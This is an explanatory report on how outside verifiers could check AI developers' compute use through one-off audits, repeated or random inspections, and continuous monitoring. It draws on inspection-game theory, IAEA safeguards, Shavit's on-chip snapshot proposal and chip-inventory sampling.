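# Verifying how AI developers use compute through repeated inspection, reporting and monitoring, compared with one-off audits

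## What a compute check has to establish

In compute verification, an outside party, the verifier, checks how much computing power an AI developer has, where it is and what the developer does with it. A company or government makes a statement about its machines, and the verifier tests whether the statement is true. Nuclear arms control is the nearest model. In both fields, an inspector who visits only once learns mostly about the day of the visit.

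"Compute" means both the computing work that chips do and their capacity to do it. Verifiers are interested in it because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas a large AI project often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Very few firms make those chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

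A verifier could in principle track a resource other than compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. They found the alternatives worse because electricity has too many other uses and stored data or code takes up too little space to find.

### Units and a formula

An AI chip here means a high-end data-centre processor built for AI work. Nvidia's H100 is a common reference point. Operators, the companies or state agencies that run data centres, connect thousands of these chips into a cluster. They may use the cluster for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, or inference, in which a finished model produces outputs. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, but inference can also use a lot of compute because an operator can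 run many copies of the finished model at once.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second measures speed. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second. Real workloads run slower, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves.

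Most large operators own more than one kind of chip, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing speed of an H100 counts as two. This measure is rough because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect what a cluster can do.

The total work of a cluster over some period follows from four numbers:

total compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

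A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation does 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size at which some laws begin to place duties on developers, would therefore take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Half as many chips could do the same run in 58 days. A limit on the size of a training run therefore differs from a limit on the size of a cluster, and a verifier who has counted the chips still needs to know how long they ran and at what utilisation.

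A verifier can count chips and look up their peak speed, but how hard the chips ran is more difficult to establish, because utilisation changes with the workload and the operator knows it far better than anyone outside. If the verifier believes the example cluster runs at 40% utilisation when it really runs at 44%, the difference over a year is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the entire training run used.

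### Chips, work and purpose

When a developer says it is keeping within a compute limit, it may be making up to three separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The simplest claim to check is how many chips there are, what kind they are, and which sites they are at. An export authority may need only this information to tell whether a shipment stayed with its licensed buyer.

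A compute check also has to establish how much work the chips did over a given period. The example cluster might have run at full capacity for a month or stood half idle, and the chip count would be the same either way. A ceiling on training compute applies to this amount of work, measured in FLOP, or at least to the part that went into one model.

Finally, the verifier has to establish what the compute was used for. Suppose it has established that a cluster performed 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The operator could have trained one very large model, trained several smaller ones, or served customers with a model it finished last year. The verifier can't check a rule that limits training but not inference until it can tell these uses apart. Baker and colleagues describe it as a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how the operator uses it.

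The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. It is much less hopeful about verifying what goes on inside models, because current techniques for interpreting them are not good enough for one party to prove such things to another. One reason for the interest in compute is that the properties people care about most, such as whether a model is dangerous, are the hardest to check directly.

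But compute is an imperfect stand-in for those properties. A compute check can show that a developer kept to a rule about compute, but it can't show whether the rule was a good one. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier might establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, and still not know whether the rule addressed the risk behind it. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models with dangerous capabilities may need little compute.

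### Declared and undeclared compute

For each of these claims, the verifier has to know that what the operator reported is correct and that the operator did not leave anything out. An accountant faces the same two problems with a company's books, because every entry can be accurate even if the books omit a second bank account.

Baker and colleagues build their framework on this split, starting from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. First, anyone who owns or uses AI compute on a large scale confidentially declares both the clusters and their uses. The reports on use are more sensitive because they would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training code. A list of data centres is less useful to a competitor. It might help an adversary choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told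 each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

For declared compute, the verifier must confirm that the operator did the training or inference it reported, and that this activity complied with the rules. An accurate report can still describe a violation, such as the release of a model without a required approval. For undeclared compute, the verifier must rule out unreported work on known clusters, and must also rule out unreported clusters, whether inside a known data centre or on a separate site. If all four checks succeed, no large-scale violation should remain, because the checks cover both declared and undeclared compute.

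Applied to chips, work and purpose, the split looks like this:

| Claim | What the operator declared is correct | Nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The listed chips exist and are at the stated sites | No other large cluster exists, at a known site or elsewhere |
| Work | Each reported workload used the compute stated for it | The reported workloads account for everything the declared chips did |
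| Purpose | Each workload was what the operator says it was, and the rules allow it | No unreported workload served a forbidden purpose |

The right-hand column is generally harder to establish. An operator can help to prove that a reported training run took place by producing its records, but no single document proves that there was no second run. A verifier can instead add up all the reported uses of a set of chips and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. This method, called compute accounting, works only if the list of chips is complete.

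For this reason, Baker and colleagues judge a verification scheme by its weakest part. If a scheme has a 90% chance of catching a false report about a training run but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, it has about a 20% chance of catching a state that is determined to cheat and can choose how. Spending more on auditing the reports would barely change that. They concede that this is a simplification, since it ignores a violator who spreads small violations across several categories. To address this, they propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the threshold that matters overall, perhaps at half.

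Some claims need much less checking. A developer that only wants to show it used a certain amount of compute for a particular purpose is making a positive claim, so the verifier doesn't have to search for hidden sites. The full set of checks is necessary for a negative claim, such as a claim that nobody trained a model above a given size or that a company stopped training for two months.

Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to "large-scale" compute use, meaning roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the example run. Below roughly that level, a verifier would have to intrude on smaller businesses and eventually on consumer hardware, and small violations would be indistinguishable from measurement error. They suggest that the practical threshold could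 be far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. They avoid tying the definition to any current chip model because today's industrial hardware may be in people's homes some years from now.

### Once, repeatedly or all the time

A one-off audit is a single examination of a site, a set of records or a claim, with no follow-up scheduled. Repeated inspection involves recurring visits or record checks, on fixed dates or at random. Continuous monitoring has no gaps between checks and relies on instruments or on staff who stay at the site.

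The difference matters more for claims about what the chips have done than for claims about how many there are. A visitor can count chips in an afternoon or a week, though the count starts to go out of date once the visitor leaves. An auditor can observe only the work done during the visit, and depends on logs that the operator kept for everything earlier. The example cluster needs only 29 days for its 10^26 FLOP, so the operator could start and finish the run between two quarterly visits. Baker and colleagues assume that verification happens periodically and describe six layers of it, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff.

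### Who wants the check

Domestic regulators have the most obvious need for compute checks, because a rule that applies above a certain amount of compute is hard to enforce if they must take each company's word for the amount. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Export authorities have a narrower interest in how buyers use exported chips. In 2025, when the United States was restricting sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, Baker and colleagues argued that reliable checks on this use could let American firms sell more chips abroad without giving up the security aims of the restrictions.

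Rival states have the most to lose from an unreliable check. If one government restrains its AI industry while another secretly continues, the first weakens itself and may do little to reduce the danger. Companies that promise restraint face a similar risk from their competitors, and this became a practical concern in 2026.

In July of that year, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The letter does not mention verification, but it describes companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down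 alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, and it is hard to see a way out unless each party can find out what the others are doing.

What a verifier would have to find out depends on what pacing means, and people disagree about that. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are created. A record of training compute would be at least indirect evidence of that. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes it to mean that companies should move resources from the riskiest work into safer activities once automated research passes a danger threshold. A company could do this, or fail to do it, without changing its number of chips or its total FLOP, so only evidence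 about the purpose of the compute would show whether it had.

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like that of employees. He called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. He also suggested a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors, which he likened to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The same article fairly points out that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down.

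By the end of November the speed limit had become more specific. Amodei's outline for legislation included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a rule would be difficult to check with compute figures alone. The company could keep running the new model for customers during the wait, so its chips would be busy either way, and the verifier would have to know whether some of that inference was going into research on the successor. Evaluators working on site might be able to tell. Amodei's plan also extends to agreements with authoritarian governments, which may not allow on-site evaluators, and he acknowledges that verifying compliance there is a serious challenge.

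## Choosing between a single audit, repeated inspections and continuous monitoring

How often a verifier needs to check depends on how long a violation lasts, how soon it does harm, and whether its traces survive until the next visit. For example, if a company broke the 60- to 90-day waiting period in Amodei's outline, the violation would be over within three months, and an auditor who came once a year would usually arrive too late to see it.

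Some violations last indefinitely. If an operator secretly moves 10,000 chips to another site and leaves them there, an inspector can find the shortfall a week or a year later. But a prohibited training run lasts only weeks, and some violations might last a single day and leave no trace. A verifier would need to be on site 329 days a year to have a 90% chance of seeing a one-day violation, and might as well install instruments or station staff there permanently.

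Harm can also come before the next check. Inspection theorists often borrow from reliability engineering, as in *Imperfect Inspection Games*, where the damage from a failure depends on how long it goes undetected, and extra inspections shorten that time but cost money. With evenly spaced checks, the average wait between a violation and the next check is half the interval, so about 15 days for monthly checks and six months for yearly ones. A six-month delay could matter a great deal after a prohibited training run. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can copy a finished model's weights without anyone noticing and run them on consumer hardware. A verifier who finds the run afterwards can still punish the developer but probably can't recall the model.

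The date of an audit matters much less when computing activity leaves lasting traces. If a chip or an outside party keeps a record that the operator can't alter, one audit can cover the whole period since the record began. Logs on the operator's own servers are weaker evidence because the operator may have edited them.

A single audit is also enough for a fact that can't change, such as how much compute went into a finished model. But fewer facts are fixed than one might expect. A building's design can change, so the IAEA verifies the design of a nuclear facility when it is new and then goes back periodically to confirm that the information still holds.

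### The odds of arriving during a run

Suppose the 29-day example run leaves no usable records, so the verifier must be there while it is happening. Suppose also that each visit lasts one day, that the operator chooses the run's start date without knowing when the visits are, and that it doesn't stop the run when an inspector appears. The most generous assumption is that an inspector present during the run recognises it.

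One visit on a random day of the year then has a 29 in 365 chance of falling within the run, or about 8%. Twelve visits on independently chosen random days do better:

1 − (1 − 29/365)^12 ≈ 63%

Twelve visits on random dates have less than twelve times the 8% chance of detection that a single visit has, because random dates bunch together. Two visits may fall in the same week and leave the following two months empty. The verifier would need 28 visits to reach a 90% chance of detection.

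The verifier can reduce the bunching by choosing one random day in each calendar month. If the run falls within one month of average length, the chance of catching it is about 95%. If the run is split evenly across two months, each visit has about a 48% chance of catching it, and the combined chance is about 73%.

Evenly spaced visits leave no large gaps. A visit on the first of every month would catch about 95% of 29-day runs that started on arbitrary dates. But an operator who knew the dates could avoid detection by fitting the entire run between two visits.

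| Schedule | Chance that a visit falls within the 29-day run |
|---|---|
| One random day a year | 8% |
| Twelve independent random days a year | 63% |
| One random day in each month | 73% to 95% |
| Evenly spaced monthly visits, operator unaware of the dates | About 95% |
| Evenly spaced monthly visits, operator plans around them | 0% |

These figures depend heavily on the length of the run. With twice as many chips, the operator would finish in 14.5 days, and twelve independent random visits would have only a 39% chance of catching the run. The chance is also 39% if the run lasts 29 days but an inspector on site recognises it only half the time. If the run is shorter and inspectors recognise it only half the time, the chance drops to about 21%. A schedule that works for today's clusters could therefore become inadequate if the operator buys more chips.

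### When the operator knows it will be inspected

The gap between 95% and zero for the same monthly visits comes entirely from what the operator knows. Game theorists have studied this problem as "inspection games" since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The crucial assumption is that a violator plans its violation strategically. This makes the problem different from inspecting a machine for faults, because an operator might wait for the inspector to leave before breaking the rules.

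If the verifier always inspects on the first of the month, the operator does best by violating between inspections. If the verifier then moves its inspections to catch those violations, the operator should change its timing again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. Each side therefore has to make its timing unpredictable, and random inspection dates work better than fixed ones.

Even random inspection dates can help an operator that knows how many visits to expect. If the verifier promises exactly one visit a year on a random day, the operator knows after that visit that nobody will return before January, and the 8% chance of detection falls to zero for the rest of the year. One random visit per month has the same flaw to a lesser degree, since an early visit leaves the rest of the month free of inspections. The figures of 73% to 95% hold only for an operator that commits to a start date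 before seeing when inspectors come.

Bernhard von Stengel, one of the mathematicians who developed the theory, has studied games in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over time. In the abstract of a talk for MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he describes optimal randomised strategies for both sides and a way for the inspector to induce legal behaviour, but only "as long as inspections remain". A verifier can avoid running out by deciding at random each day whether to visit, with a 12 in 365 chance of doing so. This averages twelve visits a year and has about a 62% chance of catching a 29-day run, whenever it starts. It is no better on average than choosing twelve random days, but the operator cannot use past visits to predict future ones. The drawback is an unpredictable workload, with seven visits in some years and eighteen in others.

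A verifier may not need a high chance of catching each violation if it can make violations unprofitable. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968, in his work on crime. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a violation doesn't pay if

detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation

This form of the condition assumes that the violator keeps the gain even after detection, which is realistic for a model that someone has already copied. The penalty must be more than about 12.6 times the gain if the detection probability is 8%, but only about 1.6 times the gain if it is 63%.

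Suppose that a prohibited run is worth $10 million to a company and the penalty is $100 million. To deter the company, the verifier needs a more than 10% chance of detecting the run. One random visit isn't quite enough, but two give about a 15% chance, provided that the company can't tell when the second has taken place. Two visits would miss about 85% of such runs, but they would still deter a company that compared the expected penalty with the gain.

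The verifier also has to convince the operator that it will keep inspecting. If every operator complied, inspections would start to seem a waste of money, and a verifier under pressure to save might cancel them. Operators would then have a reason to cheat again. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) addresses this through "leadership", in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it. The inspector announces the probability of a visit but keeps the dates secret. If this probability is just above Becker's threshold and the operator believes it, complying is the operator's best choice. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the idea to inspections that can produce false alarms, and also finds that announcing the procedure leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

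False alarms limit how far a verifier should rely on large penalties. If each visit to a compliant site has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, an honest operator visited twelve times a year has a 46% chance of at least one. An automatic $100 million penalty would then be unreasonable, so an alarm has to start an investigation instead. The verifier has to budget for those investigations when it decides how often to visit.

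Rare checks with large penalties therefore best suit companies under a government that can impose those penalties, and are much less suitable for rival states. There may be no one who can seriously penalize a major power, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage may consider it worth any penalty it could face. Shavit designed his scheme for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which would like to cheat but only if it can still appear compliant. A 15% chance of detection is of little use against a state that doesn't mind being caught once it has finished, so the verifier needs to find the violation early enough to respond.

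### How the IAEA sets its intervals

The IAEA has had to apply this reasoning to schedule its inspections. Its main worry is that a state will divert nuclear material from a declared facility and make a weapon before inspectors notice. It therefore starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary uses conversion times to set three target detection times, called timeliness detection goals.

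| Material | What a state would still have to do | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is not in irradiated fuel | Convert it to metal if necessary and shape it | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated reactor fuel | Separate them chemically from the fuel first | 1–3 months | Three months |
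| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | Enrich the uranium, or irradiate the material in a reactor to produce weapon-usable material | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear components. They also leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA's goals match these estimates only roughly. A state could convert plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month goal, so the IAEA has evidently accepted some risk to keep the number of visits manageable.

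The goals apply to the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state removes this much at once, and protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts until they add up. Frequent interim checks guard against abrupt diversion, while a complete accounting of the material, usually over a year, guards against protracted diversion. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that in practice the IAEA emphasises the quantity accounting more than timeliness when it draws its conclusions. A compute verifier would face the same two problems, since an operator could do a prohibited run quickly on a whole cluster or slowly on a small part of one.

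The IAEA doesn't aim for certainty either. For checks based on material accounting, its 2001 glossary lists detection probabilities of 90% for the "high" level and 20% for the "low" level. By Becker's condition, a 20% chance of detection deters if the penalty is more than five times the gain. In the 2022 edition of the glossary, however, the IAEA calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, although it expects better detection to increase it. It usually sets the false-alarm probability at 5% or less to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate.

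The fixed calendar has since become more flexible. In 2001, the IAEA already allowed longer intervals in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In the 2022 edition, the section on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. The IAEA now decides how often to check each state based on factors such as the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and whether inspectors can make random visits at short notice. A state can in effect earn less frequent inspections, but only after the IAEA has a good deal of evidence that nothing is missing.

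The IAEA's method for setting inspection intervals would work for compute, but the intervals themselves would not. The nearest equivalent of conversion time is the length of the shortest training run that breaks the rule, which is 29 days on the example cluster and about a week on one four times as large. The physical steps in making a weapon change slowly, and the IAEA's conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001. But the shortest run that breaks the rule gets shorter whenever an operator adds chips or buys faster ones, so a treaty that specified monthly visits could be out of date within a year or two. It would be safer for the treaty to specify how to calculate the interval than to fix its length.

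### Snapshots that cover the time between visits

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that every chip automatically keep samples of its work so that inspectors could detect a prohibited run even after it had ended.

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy holds only a fragment of the weights. The operator stores this snapshot and can keep it confidential. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string of digits that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the data. It stores the hash in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because an operator that knew the schedule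 could put false weights in memory just beforehand.

The operator must also keep a transcript of each training run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Later, the verifier picks chips at random from a directory of all the chips the operator owns. An inspector examines each chip at the data centre or at a neutral site to which the operator sends it. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The operator then has to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and the verifier tests whether the training it describes would have produced those weights. If it would, the verifier can use the transcript to determine whether the run broke the rules.

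Suppose the limit on a training run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the example cluster uses all 100,000 chips to reach twice that. It spends the last 14.5 days above the limit. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a given chip has a 1 − e^(−1.45), or about 77%, chance of taking at least one in that period. An inspector who examined two randomly chosen chips would have about a 94% chance of finding evidence of the violation, compared with 8% for a random visit without snapshots. The inspector would have the same chance months later, as long as the hashes and the matching records survived.

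The task is harder if the operator uses only a small part of its fleet. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to sample in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

Here *p* is the detection probability that the verifier wants, *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the work one chip can do in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips the operator owns. The fraction *H/(aTC)* is the smallest share of the fleet that could have done the run in that time. The expression with *e* is the chance that a chip in the run took a snapshot, where *f* is the number of snapshots per day and *Tm* is the length of the monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. The rest of the formula gives the number of chips the verifier must draw to find at least one that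 holds evidence with probability *p*.

Shavit applied this to H100 chips, with a 90% detection probability and detection within 30 days of the end of the run:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips sampled per year, owner of 1,000 | Owner of 100,000 | Owner of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM, Google's 2022 model) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
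| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips to do it in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors would need to examine only 60 of 100,000 chips in a year for a run slightly larger than the example, but almost a quarter of them for a run the size of GPT-3's. Sampling therefore works well for the largest runs but quickly becomes impractical as runs get smaller. The formula also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. A verifier who wants to enforce a limit strictly can set *H* to half of it, but will need about twice as many samples.

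Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. He assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector was an untested guess. The number of chips to examine rises in proportion to the total number of chips and their speed. For a larger run of 10^26 FLOP, the same formula gives about a tenth as many.

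The calculation assumes that the rest of the system works, but the main difficulties are there. Chipmakers would have to build in firmware that the operator can't replace without leaving physical signs, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Governments would have to know who owns every chip. AI chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit had no straightforward way to tell which jobs should produce snapshots. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest.

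The transcripts present a deeper problem because the verifier needs a test that an honest operator will pass and that a dishonest one can't pass with an invented training history. Shavit started from proof-of-learning, in which the verifier re-runs short segments of the training and compares the results. Other researchers had already fooled early versions of proof-of-learning. Shavit's verifier faces a harder case, since the operator knows the true history and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. He left designing a secure and efficient test as an open problem.

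Developers have since built parts of such a system. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs a training job for a developer and produces a signed record of it, with hashes of the files involved. A verifier can use these to detect later tampering. The prototype handles classification and regression tasks on tables and images, which are tiny compared with a frontier training run. *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) sets out a protocol that signs records of successive training updates and hashes the state of the model's optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the weights. Both make a training record harder to falsify, but neither would detect training outside the system, for which Shavit relies on the chip directory and physical sampling.

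Some researchers propose having the hardware do more of the verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure receipts for every workload, which an operator could combine to state, for example, that a set of chips did no AI work in a particular month. The receipts would cover the whole month instead of a sample of moments. But the hardware is not ready, and in 2026 a regulator still could not buy the system Shavit had proposed three years earlier. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and put on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. He also found that the EU, the United States and the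 UK had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Even with a finished version, the interval between inspections would still matter. The operator has to store its transcripts until the verifier has inspected them, and the intermediate copies of a large model may take up terabytes each. Longer gaps between visits therefore require more storage, and they also delay the discovery of any violation. Frequent snapshots, however, may force thousands of connected chips to pause while one of them makes its copy.

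### What a single audit does better

A verifier with 120 inspector-days could send ten people for one day every month, or send the same ten people once for twelve days. The monthly visits are better for catching a run in progress. The long visit gives the team time to check purchase records against the chips, interview engineers, and follow up on answers that don't make sense. This makes it more useful for a question about one finished model, such as whether the developer used the compute it reported. A single audit can also be much cheaper, since the verifier doesn't have to maintain a standing inspectorate and the operator doesn't have to prepare for visits all year.

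The operator has its own reasons to prefer a single audit. Every visit could let outsiders see model weights, training methods or the layout of a sensitive site, and a spy could try to exploit a permanent monitoring system at any time. For a single audit, the two sides can agree on a small team, a limited set of documents and an end date for access. Shavit's suggestion that operators send chips to a neutral site addresses the same concern, since some operators may not want inspectors in their data centres at all.

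The burden that verification places on developers can affect whether a scheme exists at all. Shavit cites research on arms control suggesting that the most stringent measures may be of limited use because they make parties less likely to comply. He thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead on their training compute much more readily than a 20% overhead. A modest audit that several companies accept may therefore do more good than continuous monitoring that all of them refuse, provided nobody presents the audit as proof of what happened during the rest of the year.

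One-off audits can also be done now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before use, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Shavit likewise urges companies to practise physical inspections with nonprofits and governments, partly so that cost estimates can be based on experience rather than guesses.

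The first such count can serve as the baseline for later checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first locate the chips and then install security cameras to make sure that none leave the building. The count is a one-off audit and the cameras are continuous monitoring, but the cameras are of little use unless the count was right.

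## Confirming the declared chips

An inspector counting chips starts with a list of the chips and their locations, so that they can look for each one and ask about any that are missing. Without the list, they would see rows of identical machines in the data centre and couldn't tell whether 500 others had been removed last month.

Most of the practical experience with confirming declared chips comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, needs to know whether chips sold to a company in Malaysia, for example, are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that BIS, an exporter or an independent auditor could introduce within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks could later help to monitor international AI agreements. However,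 an operator under a limit on its fleet would be tempted to declare too few chips, whereas a smuggler claims to have chips that are already gone.

### The list and the paper trail

The operator first sends the verifier an inventory of every chip's serial number and a rack map showing which cabinet holds each chip. It also sends the export licences, a statement of what the chips are for, and their arrival logs, and names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inventory should be correct as of a stated date, because chips fail and are moved.

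The verifier then compares the list with records that other companies and agencies hold. It first checks that the export licence, the purchase order, the invoice and the export filing all give the same buyer, quantity and destination. Next, it compares those documents with records of how the goods moved, which are the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the document that travels with a shipment) and the warehouse's receiving reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the whole chain, since following every chip would be impractical.

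Chips get harder to trace with each sale. Some data centres buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others from resellers, which are many small, scattered firms. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips, but they must make inquiries when they see warning signs. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

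Sales records are more useful for tracing a diverted chip once it has been found than for detecting the diversion. In 2026, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The records quickly identified the first buyer, but only after a journalist had found the servers.

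Avellar and Grunewald accordingly rate document checks as low in effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures. They also point out that BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a customer has received in total, and don't show how many it has now. The verifier has to work that out:

expected chips on site = chips delivered − chips sold, moved, returned or scrapped

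Even an honest operator's list soon goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips per year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and a six-month-old list would have about 225 wrong entries. The verifier therefore needs the operator's repair log as well as its inventory.

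A chip registry would keep the sum up to date. In a simple version, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when it left the factory, and every owner would report its location, sale or disposal. The verifier could then notice if two sites claimed the same serial number, or if a chip had left one owner without reaching the next. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up such a registry and use it to choose chips for inspection. Ideally it would also cover chips that foreign companies re-export, but those companies and their governments would have to cooperate. Some of those governments lack the information. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies are buying its chips.

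### How many chips to examine

Suppose a share *f* of the listed chips is missing or fake. A chip drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such chips are all genuine with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, the verifier must bring this probability down to 5%. The sample therefore has to be

n ≈ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *f* is small, this is close to 3 ÷ *f*. The formula slightly overstates the sample for a small fleet, because the verifier never draws the same chip twice.

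| Share missing or fake | Sample from the formula | Exact sample, 10,000 chips | Exact sample, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 1% | 299 | 294 | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 | 2,950 |

The number of checks needed to detect that a given share of chips is missing hardly depends on the size of the fleet, just as a pollster doesn't need a much larger sample in a larger country. But a verifier who is worried about a given number of missing chips needs more checks in a larger fleet. If 1,000 chips are missing, about 300 checks will probably reveal a shortfall in a fleet of 100,000, but a fleet of a million requires about 3,000.

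If the inspectors check 299 chips and find them all, they have good evidence that less than 1% of the list is false. Almost 1,000 of the 100,000 chips could still be missing. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to do the 10^26 FLOP of the example training run, so a gap of that size would matter little for a limit on such runs. An export authority that wanted to stop 1,000 chips from reaching a military laboratory would have to sample more chips.

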